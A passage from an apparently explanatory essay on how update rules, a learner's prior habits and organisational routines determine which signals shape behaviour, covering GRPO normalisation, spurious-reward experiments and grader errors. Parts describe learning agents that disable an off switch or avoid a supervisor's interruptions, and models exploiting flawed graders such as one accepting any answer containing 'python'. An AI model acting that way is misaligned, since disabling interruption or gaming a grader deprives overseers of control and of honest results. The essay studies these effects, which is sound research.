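- Q-learning credits each reward to the action that the agent executed. If the safety system turns "forward" into "stop", the reward changes the estimate for "stop" and leaves the estimate for "forward" alone. For the next state the target uses the highest estimate, whether or not the safety system would allow that action. The probability of a modification therefore appears nowhere in the equations that the final estimates satisfy.
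- Virtual Sarsa uses the same rule as Safe Sarsa. Its target contains an action drawn from the virtual policy, so it also leaves the modification out.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the agent executed. Modifications at later steps therefore lower the value of the states where they happen. But the algorithm still chooses the current action as if nothing would modify it.
- Evolution strategies keep no table of estimates. They try many variants of a policy, add up the reward that each one earns, and move towards the better variants. Every modification that affects the total counts, including one to the current action.

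Empirical Sarsa gives an agent a reason to avoid places where a supervisor might override it, but no reason to disguise its current choice. Evolution strategies give it a reason to do both. The equations behind Empirical Sarsa may have no solution, and Langlois and Everitt construct an example in which every candidate policy gives the agent a reason to switch to another.

### The off switch and the whisky

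They tested the four algorithms in two small grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues had designed. In Off-Switch, the agent walks through a square on its way to a goal, and half the time a supervisor stops it there for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by first pressing a button that disables the switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's chosen one 90% of the time.

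| Algorithm | Value used for the next step | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest estimate | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Estimate for an action drawn from the policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Estimate for the action executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None; total reward of the episode | Yes | No |

In a third environment the four algorithms settled on three different policies.

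No algorithm did what a designer would want in both grid worlds, because a designer wants the agent to disregard the supervisor's interventions but take account of its own drunkenness, and the formula treats both as modified actions. Q-learning estimates the value of the square with the supervisor as if the agent could always walk on, so the button looks like a pointless detour and the agent leaves it alone. It also estimates the value of drinking as if the agent could walk straight to the goal afterwards, so the whisky looks like a bonus with no drawback.

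Langlois and Everitt point out that engineers can separate the two cases by changing what the learner records. Suppose the drunken agent chooses to go right and stumbles left. If the learner records only that the agent went left, Q-learning learns nothing about the risk of stumbling. If it records that the agent chose right and ended up on the left, stumbling becomes part of how the world responds to that choice, and Q-learning will avoid the whisky. Engineers can still record the supervisor's interventions as executed actions. The method works only when the modification depends on what the policy would do in the current state, and engineers must know in advance which modifications the agent should take into account.

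Leike and colleagues had instead suggested that Q-learning and Sarsa behave differently because Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, while an off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa counts against this explanation because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. The relevant difference is whether the update target uses the next action the agent actually executes.

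These results strengthen the case against predicting behaviour from incentives alone. Disabling the switch earned more reward in the real environment under all four algorithms, but only two learned to do it. Langlois and Everitt draw influence diagrams for the algorithms, but here too they first had to analyse the update target to know which diagram to draw.

Within their assumptions, the proofs are stronger evidence than the experiments, which are modest. The learners were tables of numbers in tiny grids, and the researchers shrank the whisky grid and biased the random actions away from the goal to make learning easier. In Off-Switch, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies.

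REINFORCE behaves differently from all four algorithms, and Langlois and Everitt leave a precise analysis of it to future work. The formula gives some idea of why it differs. The average update equals a covariance, and doesn't depend on the baseline, only if the policy itself generates the actions. Suppose a supervisor always replaces action 1 with action 0 and the learner updates on the action it executed. In the earlier two-action example, every step is then (R₀ − b) × (−p). The baseline now determines the direction of learning, because the policy moves towards the supervisor's choice if the reward for action 0 is above the baseline and away from it if the reward is below. This happens even though the learner never sees what action 1 would have earned.

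### How a group of answers changes a reward

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, usually nobody overrides its words, but the update rule still transforms the rewards before they change any parameters. GRPO, the method in the arithmetic experiment with hints, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

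Suppose the model answers a question eight times, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
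|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The grader gives every right answer the same reward, but the only right answer in a group gets seven times the advantage of a right answer in a group with one mistake. An answer's effect on the policy therefore depends heavily on the other answers the model happened to produce.

Dividing by the standard deviation works like a step size that adapts to each question, according to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), which analyses a simplified case with one correct answer per question. Some developers have removed the division because it also changes how much weight easy and hard questions receive.

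The division causes another problem when developers want several things at once, such as a correct answer in a required format. Developers commonly add the rewards together and normalise the total. For example, a group might contain two answers, each with its rewards written in brackets, correctness first and format second.

- If the answers score (0, 0) and (1, 0), the totals are 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1.
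- If they score (0, 0) and (1, 1), the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and the standard deviation are both 1, so the advantages are again −1 and +1.

The grader distinguished an answer that met one requirement from an answer that met both, but the update is the same size either way. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, analyse this loss of distinctions. (They get ±0.71 in place of ±1 because they use the version of the standard deviation that divides by n − 1.)

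They propose normalising each reward separately within the group, then adding the results. In the first pair above, correctness contributes −1 and +1 and format contributes nothing, because both answers scored 0 on it. In the second pair, both rewards contribute −1 and +1, so the advantages are −2 and +2. A final normalisation across the batch of questions keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and preserves the difference between the two pairs.

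Separate normalisation can also give different advantages to answers with equal totals. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves that adding rewards before normalising gives the same advantage to every combination with the same total, and that normalising first generally does not. Suppose one of four answers is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the last is wrong and badly formatted. The first three have equal totals, so GRPO gives each of them +0.58. With separate normalisation, the correct answer gets +0.73 and the two well-formatted ones get +0.42, because correctness was rarer in this group. Developers who value the two requirements equally might not want this.

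Separate normalisation does not recover every distinction. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that each total 1, because two meet only the first requirement and the third meets only the second. They write that separate normalisation would produce non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights every advantage is zero. The first reward contributes 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, and the second contributes −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41.

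### What separate normalisation changed in practice

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools. The reward for correctness ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for following the required format was 0 or 1. The results for the smaller model are averages over five runs.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
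| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate normalisation | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row shows most clearly how much the update rule matters. The grader rewarded correct format in every run, but when the researchers removed one division from the update rule, the model never learned the format. They attribute this to unstable training, but scale may also be a cause. When the answers in a group differ only in format, the division enlarges that difference to the usual size. Without the division, the difference stays small compared with those produced by the correctness reward, which has six times the range.

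Separate normalisation itself brought smaller gains. For the larger model, accuracy rose from 39.2% with GRPO to 40.9%, and correct format from 81.6% to 82.2%.

In mathematics, the researchers rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after separate normalisation. The share of responses over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and to 6.5% with separate normalisation. The new formula therefore shortened responses while mostly avoiding a loss of accuracy. GRPO is slightly more accurate in several of the comparisons, including two of the five mathematics tests for a 7-billion-parameter model, although Liu and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms it. In coding, separate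 normalisation raised the pass rates on four benchmarks by 1 to 3 percentage points with two rewards. With three rewards, the pass rates were about equal, but fewer programs had bugs and fewer responses were too long.

The same experiments show that the weight a developer gives a reward can be a poor guide to its influence. Both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness at first declined, because writing less is easier than solving the problem. When the researchers cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong responses hardly changed, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With that change and separate normalisation, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although its share of overlong responses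 also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Later work partly confirms these findings. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained the same model with each formula, keeping the prompts, random seeds and other settings the same. With separate normalisation, accuracy reached its peak and stayed there, while with the plain sum it peaked early and then drifted down. The paper's explanation is that in a plain sum, the reward that varies more within the group dominates the advantage. *LightningRL* (2026) found that separate normalisation makes it much rarer for two answers in a group to have nearly the same advantage.

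The method still adds the rewards into one number, so, as *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues, it remains a hidden way of weighting them, and conflicting rewards can still pull the parameters in opposite directions. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) gives an example from training agents for caregivers, in which a response that scores 8 on its goal but violates a safety rule could receive a higher advantage than a safe response that scores 5. The more recent *CorrGRPO* (2026) offers a correction that can be combined with separate normalisation, but the correction then multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor. This changes how far the policy moves but not the relative sizes of the advantages.

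### Whether reward becomes the policy's goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a policy need not treat reward as its goal if reward affects it only through an update formula. The argument covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE when they train agents that do not plan with a learned model of the world. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He expects that deep reinforcement learning will not usually produce agents whose main goal is reward. He also claims that reward serves to change the network, that it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that it does not state how good an outcome is.

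Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. But its training has never strengthened acting to get the button pressed, so he sees no reason why it would start.

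Turner argues that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. This is a reply to the objection that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it. If the robot earns reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, a policy that aims at tidiness behaves identically in training to one that aims at reward, so the rewards cannot favour either. Evolution also selected for reproductive success without producing people who care about it above all else.

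Some theorems, including the convergence results for Q-learning above, guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume the learner tries everything. A person who learned that way would eventually have to travel across the world to take a very rewarding drug, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Turner's essay that a policy that chooses whatever it expects will be rewarded will tend to score higher than one that tries to complete the task. The two score the same only if the reward matches the task perfectly in training, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gave the example of human graders, where a model can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer the grader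 will like best.

Their disagreement depends on what the policy tries during training. An update can favour reward over the task only if some of the sampled attempts earn more by pursuing reward. The robot may never make such an attempt if its trainer keeps the button out of reach, but a language model that answers thousands of questions for fallible graders probably makes many. Turner's argument therefore shows that reward need not become the goal, but gives little reason to expect that it won't when the grader makes systematic mistakes. Finding out how often reward does become the goal requires measurements on trained models.

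Someone could also accept both of Turner's claims but reply that developers act as an outer optimiser that selects among update rules. They choose learning algorithms largely by how much reward the resulting policies earn, along with cost and the range of tasks a method can handle. In the work on GRPO, for example, Liu and colleagues found that a formula was losing information and measured lower scores, so they replaced it. They also rejected the variant without the division because it did even worse.

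If this is right, developers will tend to replace an update rule that leaves out useful information once they notice that it lowers their scores. They may do so even when the omission protects people. In the example with two situations, Sarsa earns more than Q-learning as long as the operator keeps interrupting, because it learns to avoid the operator. A developer who compared the two on reward alone would choose Sarsa, so anyone who wants an interruptible agent has to value interruptibility separately and accept a lower score.

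The reply does not show that the trained policy itself pursues reward. Developers also notice an omission only if it affects something they measure. An update rule alone does not determine which of a policy's habits training will strengthen, because it can only act on what the policy already does at least occasionally. Turner acknowledged that starting from a pretrained language model changes which habits training can strengthen, and that he had not yet tried to analyse how.

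## The view that the learner's starting point decides

Two learners with the same rewards, data and update rule can come to depend on different signals because they began with different knowledge and habits. On this view, we predict which signals will shape a learner by finding out what it already knows and what it learns easily.

### What rats ignore

Some of the clearest cases come from experiments on animals. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1969) trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. From time to time he turned on a signal for three minutes and ended it with a brief electric shock. Rats that expect a shock press less, so he divided the number of presses during the signal by the total number during and just before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the signal made no difference, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing during the signal.

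One group first had 16 trials in which a noise preceded the shock, then 8 trials in which the noise and a light came on together. When Kamin presented the light alone, the ratio was 0.45, so these rats had learned almost nothing about it. A second group had only the 8 trials with both signals, and its ratio for the light was 0.05. Psychologists call this effect blocking, because knowing about the noise blocked the first group from learning about the light.

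Incentives alone don't explain why only one group ignored the light. The light always came with the noise in those 8 trials, so rats in both groups could have relied on the noise and ignored the light without losing any useful information.

Rescorla and Wagner (1972) proposed an update rule that reproduces the result:

change in a cue's strength = rate × (λ − total strength of all the cues present).

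Here λ is the most strength that the shock can support, say 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a rat that is new to both cues, each cue gains 0.1 on the first trial and 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 on the second, and ends up near 0.5. For a rat that already knows the noise, the total starts at 1, so the light gains nothing. Both rats follow the same rule on the same trials, so the difference comes entirely from their starting strengths. The rule also predicts that the light will gain strength if the shock gets stronger when the light first appears, as Kamin had found.

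*Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) showed that some associations are easier to learn from the outset. The rats drank flavoured water, and each lick also set off a flash and a click. Radiation or a toxin made some of the rats ill, while others received electric shocks. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not plain water with the flashes and clicks. The rats that had received shocks did the reverse. Taste, light and sound had all accompanied the drinking, so none of them predicted illness or shock better than the others.

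Rescorla and Wagner's rule cannot reproduce this result without changes. Its learning rate is the product of one number for the cue and one for the outcome. Fitting the results from the ill rats requires a higher number for taste than for light, and fitting those from the shocked rats requires the opposite. The rule would need a separate number for each pair of cue and outcome, and those numbers would be properties of the rat rather than of the trials. Gemberling and Domjan (1982) found a similar selectivity in one-day-old rats, which had had little time to learn it.

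A defender of the incentive view could reply that natural selection set these numbers, since food makes rats ill far more often than lights do. This is plausible, but it moves the incentive to an earlier optimiser. We still have to know what a particular rat started with to predict what it will learn.

### Features that are easy to learn

Neural networks also favour some predictive features over others. In *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks mainly came to represent one of the two, and this tended to be the one that a linear formula could recover more easily from the untrained network.

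In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. A feature can be present in every input and still have low availability in this sense. They generated data with two features and varied both properties, for example by making one feature numerically larger. Linear models used the features roughly in proportion to their predictivity. Networks with even one hidden layer relied too heavily on the more available feature, although the other was more predictive.

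This challenges the idea that a good optimiser uses signals according to their value. Using the harder feature would have produced a higher score, but a network that could represent it still relied more on the easier one. Longer training or more varied data might reduce the bias, but real training runs are finite.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a video game agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The reward depended only on the coin, but the policy had learned to run right. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it.

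The coin example is limited evidence for the starting-point view. Running right and going for the coin earned the same reward, so the rewards did not determine which habit the agent would learn. Running right was probably easier to learn than recognising a coin, but the researchers did not test this by varying the agent's starting point.

### Training a language model on random rewards

A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more knowledge than a new game-playing agent. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the model's improvement could come from that knowledge. They used GRPO with five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

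| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers with something in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers may have carried some information, because many of them were close to the right ones, but the random rewards carried none. Random rewards also worked when the probability of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero nothing changed, because all answers earned the same.

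Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same random rewards, although correct rewards still helped OLMo2. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model improved later and by less than the larger one.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a behaviour that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and then predicted the output without being able to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code gradually rose to 95.6%. If both kinds of answer had kept their original accuracy, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, an increase equal to roughly half of the observed gain.

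The researchers also changed the habit directly. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they rewarded correctly formatted answers only if these contained no Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward for wrong answers still improved its MATH-500 score under the same restriction, so other habits must have contributed too.

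### How a reward without information can change a policy

A random reward is uncorrelated with anything the model writes, so the average REINFORCE update is zero. But each update still moves the policy, and over many updates the policy wanders. Clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far the policy can move, can turn this wandering into a steady drift.

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers before the model writes new ones. For each token, it calculates the ratio r of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. It then tries to increase

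min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where A is the advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. Suppose ε is 0.2, a common choice, and A is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Current ratio | Push if A = +1 | Push if A = −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |
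| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |

The average push is therefore not zero once a token leaves the range. A token that started with a probability of 0.9 can only leave the range at the bottom, where the average push is up, because exceeding the upper limit would require a probability above 1.08. A token that started at 0.05 exceeds the upper limit once its probability rises above 0.06, where the average push is down. The combined effect can favour whatever the model was already likely to write.

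*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same asymmetry as a cap on gains. Clipping lets a likely token gain more probability, in absolute terms, than an unlikely one.

The optimiser still doesn't respond to correctness. Relabelling every right answer as wrong would leave the random rewards and the updates unchanged. The drift improves the score only if the model's common habits help it answer correctly, as writing code did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

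*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) removes the reward and sets every advantage to 1. The clipped objective then increases the policy's overlap with whichever policy supplied the answers. The title refers to experiments in which rats explored a maze without food and, once food was added, ran it as if they already knew it. The paper's theorem that performance improves without rewards relies on a link between the supplied answers and good performance, which makes the result less surprising.

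### Three explanations for Qwen's gains

Clipping can change a policy in this way, but researchers disagree about whether it caused the gains. Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways, one of which was to make only one update per batch so that every ratio stayed at 1. Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable improvement over 650 steps and no comparable rise in the use of code. Some unclipped runs with other random seeds improved by chance, and others got worse.

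Chen and colleagues used similar settings and found the opposite tendency. Their unclipped runs often improved, while runs with clipping could decline. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They concluded that clipping gave no useful signal.

This calculation is less decisive than it looks. With random rewards, the ordinary part points in a different direction at each step and mostly cancels out, so its sum over n steps grows with √n. The sum of a constant bias grows with n, so a bias one seventeenth as large at each step would catch up after about 17², or roughly 300, steps, which is how long Shao and colleagues trained. But the actual bias could be much smaller than this bound allows, so the calculation doesn't confirm the clipping explanation either.

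Chen and colleagues confirm that clipping makes the policy more concentrated on a few answers, as the clipping explanation claims. They dispute that this concentration accounts for the gains in accuracy, because accuracy rose in some runs where the policy became more concentrated and in others where it became less so.

A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test questions and answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released in 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

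Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards produced unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged it. They conclude that this rules out mathematical ability as the explanation. That conclusion is too strong. The new problems were long calculations with decimal answers, so they differed from MATH-500 in more than novelty, and the model's useful habits may not help with them.

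Results on the AIME competition fit the contamination account. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the shortened questions from 2024 but none from 2025. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised its score on the 2024 questions by 10.2 points, while rewards other than correct ones changed its score on the 2025 questions by −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, each year has only 30 questions, so 10 points is about three questions.

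Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. As training with wrong-answer rewards continued, Qwen assigned more probability to the MATH-500 answers but less to the full text of questions and answers. Llama and OLMo showed no such split. The researchers also found a group of layers whose activity they could scale to raise or lower the score on contaminated questions. However, they classified a question as contaminated if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This would include any question the model had learned to solve by better reasoning, so the method partly assumes what it is supposed to show.

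The third explanation is the model's strength. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less harm to a model whose answers are mostly right. If 8 of 16 answers are right, those 8 lose 4 units of advantage on average when rewards are random rather than correct. If 14 are right, they lose only 1.75. In support, they found that random rewards improved a stronger Llama model, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. A weaker Qwen model, which may have been contaminated, did not improve as much.

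The argument about losses explains why strong models suffer less harm, but not why they improve. The average "loss" in Chen and colleagues' formula equals the whole benefit that correct rewards would have given, so right answers receive an average advantage of zero however strong the model is. The Llama experiment also cannot cleanly rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the base model and the teacher.

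The size of the gain also depends on how the untrained model is tested. Shao and colleagues later reported, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain only raised the model to the score it already got without its usual chat template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to several such papers on the same general grounds, arguing that training should at least beat good prompting, which requires no training. Oertell and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, go further and attribute the gains to such evaluation problems and to details of the algorithms.

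By late 2026 nobody had settled the dispute. In the February 2026 revision of the original paper, Shao and colleagues name clipping as the explanation, where the first version had left the mechanism open. They also write that large gains from random rewards on Qwen need not reflect improvements in capability. The evidence for contamination on MATH-500 is strong, but some gains have since appeared on problems that no model could have memorised.

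### Random rewards as a probe

The best evidence for the starting-point view comes from one of these later studies, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared two checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic problems. One came from the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The other came from shortly after the start of mid-training, a second stage with better-chosen data. The researchers stored answers from each checkpoint, attached random rewards to them, and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards, repeating each combination 16 times.

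| Source of the answers | Trained checkpoint | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more with either set of answers. Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for this difference, because it depends on how many of the rewarded answers are right, and the answers were identical across checkpoints. Contamination cannot explain gains on newly generated problems.

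Luck strongly affects these averages. In the second row, the mean gain over 16 runs is 4.5 points, or 72 points in total, and the best run contributed 66.5 of them. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The last row is more convincing, since its mean gain would still be almost 12 points without its best run.

The prompt also mattered. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction apparently prompted habits that chance rewards could strengthen.

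Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure what a model could easily learn to do. They describe three stages in OLMo-2's development. An early checkpoint hardly improved even with correct rewards. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards worked well and random ones poorly. Early in mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. This third stage is unstable, with the mean effect of random rewards ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve mid-training checkpoints and exceeding 10 points at only three.

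Random rewards contain no information about correctness, but someone who trains 16 models and reports only the most accurate one is using the correct answers to select it. Mean accuracy across the runs is therefore a fairer measure. Mao and colleagues leave open whether the training improves the model's reasoning or only makes it more reliable at producing answers it could already give.

### What correct rewards add

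Similar gains can have different causes, so the figures of 21.4 and 29.1 points do not show that correct rewards matter little, or that about three quarters of their effect has nothing to do with correctness. Shao and colleagues found that with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also wrote more code at first but later wrote less as its accuracy without code improved, a reversal that did not occur with random rewards.

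Correct rewards also worked where random rewards did little, so the optimiser clearly responded to correctness in those runs. The OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining solved 2.5% of Mao and colleagues' arithmetic problems. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards by 4.3.

The starting point still limited what correct rewards could achieve. Before training, two OLMo checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the problems. In their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Both sometimes produced right answers that an update could strengthen, but how far the improvement spread to other problems probably depended on what else each checkpoint had learned.

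### How much grader error training tolerates

Most real graders fall between correct and random. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, analyse a grader that accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a right one with probability ρ₁. Let R\* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then

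ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × R\*.

If the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, a difference of 0.7 instead of the 1 that a perfect grader would give. The constant 0.1 drops out of the covariance formula, so the average update keeps its direction but shrinks by 30%. Learning reverses only if the two error rates add up to more than 1. This assumes that the grader's errors are independent of everything about an answer except whether it is right.

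Cai and colleagues point out that rescaling the rewards so that right answers again average 1 and wrong ones 0 changes nothing in GRPO, because normalising the rewards within each group cancels the rescaling. They therefore apply their corrections after that step. One correction requires only ρ₁, the rate at which right answers are rejected. With ρ₁ = 0.2, it gives accepted answers a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones −0.8, so right answers average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong answers average −0.7 if 10% of them are accepted.

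Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and found that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning. The formula contains nothing about the learner, so it cannot explain why one model collapsed and the other did not.

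Errors that a policy can exploit are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. When the grader instead accepted any answer that began with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage tracked the extra reward the word earned multiplied by how often the model already used it, so a flaw that is harmless for one model can ruin another.

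Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested language models as graders of medical, legal and financial answers. Models trained with one inexpensive grader scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best grader in each comparison, and that grader's estimated cost was about 1% of the reference graders'. A grader's agreement with the reference graders didn't reliably predict how well the models trained with it would score. However, the researchers chose the inexpensive grader after seeing the results. Other language models judged the final answers, so errors shared by the graders and judges could have gone unnoticed.

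The results also depended on the model being trained. On difficult medical questions, training with a weak grader still improved an 8-billion-parameter model, but it left a 1.7-billion-parameter model scoring well below where it started.

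## The view that organisational routine decides

In a company or a city government, people rather than a formula determine which information enters a decision. Some collect a record, others pass it on or leave it out, and somebody signs the promotion or the release. On this view, we predict what an organisation will respond to by finding out who gathers each signal, who receives it, and which results can stop a decision under the existing procedure. The call centre's manager may ignore the log of starting times simply because the appraisal form has no box for it.

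### Why organisations gather what they don't use

Martha Feldman and James March argued in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981) that organisations gather far more information than they use. People ask for reports and don't read them, make decisions before the information they requested arrives, and ask for more before looking at what they have. This is odd if the purpose of information is to improve decisions, because information that cannot change a decision would then be worthless.

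Part of the explanation is that the people who collect information are usually not the people who decide. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a blog summary of the article, says that collectors tend to care about volume and users about relevance. Decision makers also know that others will judge them with hindsight. Market research makes a manager whose new product fails look unlucky rather than careless, so managers have a reason to commission it even after deciding to launch. Organisations keep other records to monitor staff or sales, and these affect a decision only when something goes wrong. When departments compete, each supplies figures that favour its own case, so readers learn to distrust all the figures.

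Feldman and March put most weight on another reason, which is that gathering information signals competence. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a decision was good, but they can see whether the people who made it followed an approved process, and a thick file suggests that they did.

In the new product example, the research protects the manager because it exists, while its contents have no effect on the launch. An observer who saw the thick file and concluded that the launch depended on the research would be wrong.

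The article relies on argument and observation, and does not measure what share of an organisation's information goes unused. Feldman and March did not think that organisations are simply foolish. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes them contrasting that conclusion with an attempt to find out why reasonably successful organisations behave like this. He makes that attempt, looking for the answer in conflicts of interest. Richard Cyert and March had written in 1963 that individuals have goals and "collectivities of people do not". If so, an influence diagram with a single objective misrepresents a company, because the sales and finance departments may each be maximising something different.

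Gibbons also describes work by Powell in which ignoring information can be sensible. If a manager reacts to whatever employees report, employees will spend time shaping their reports. A fixed rule, such as promotion by seniority, removes that incentive but ignores real differences in merit. An organisation may therefore adopt a routine for good reasons and continue to exclude signals long after those reasons have gone.

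### Kerr's folly

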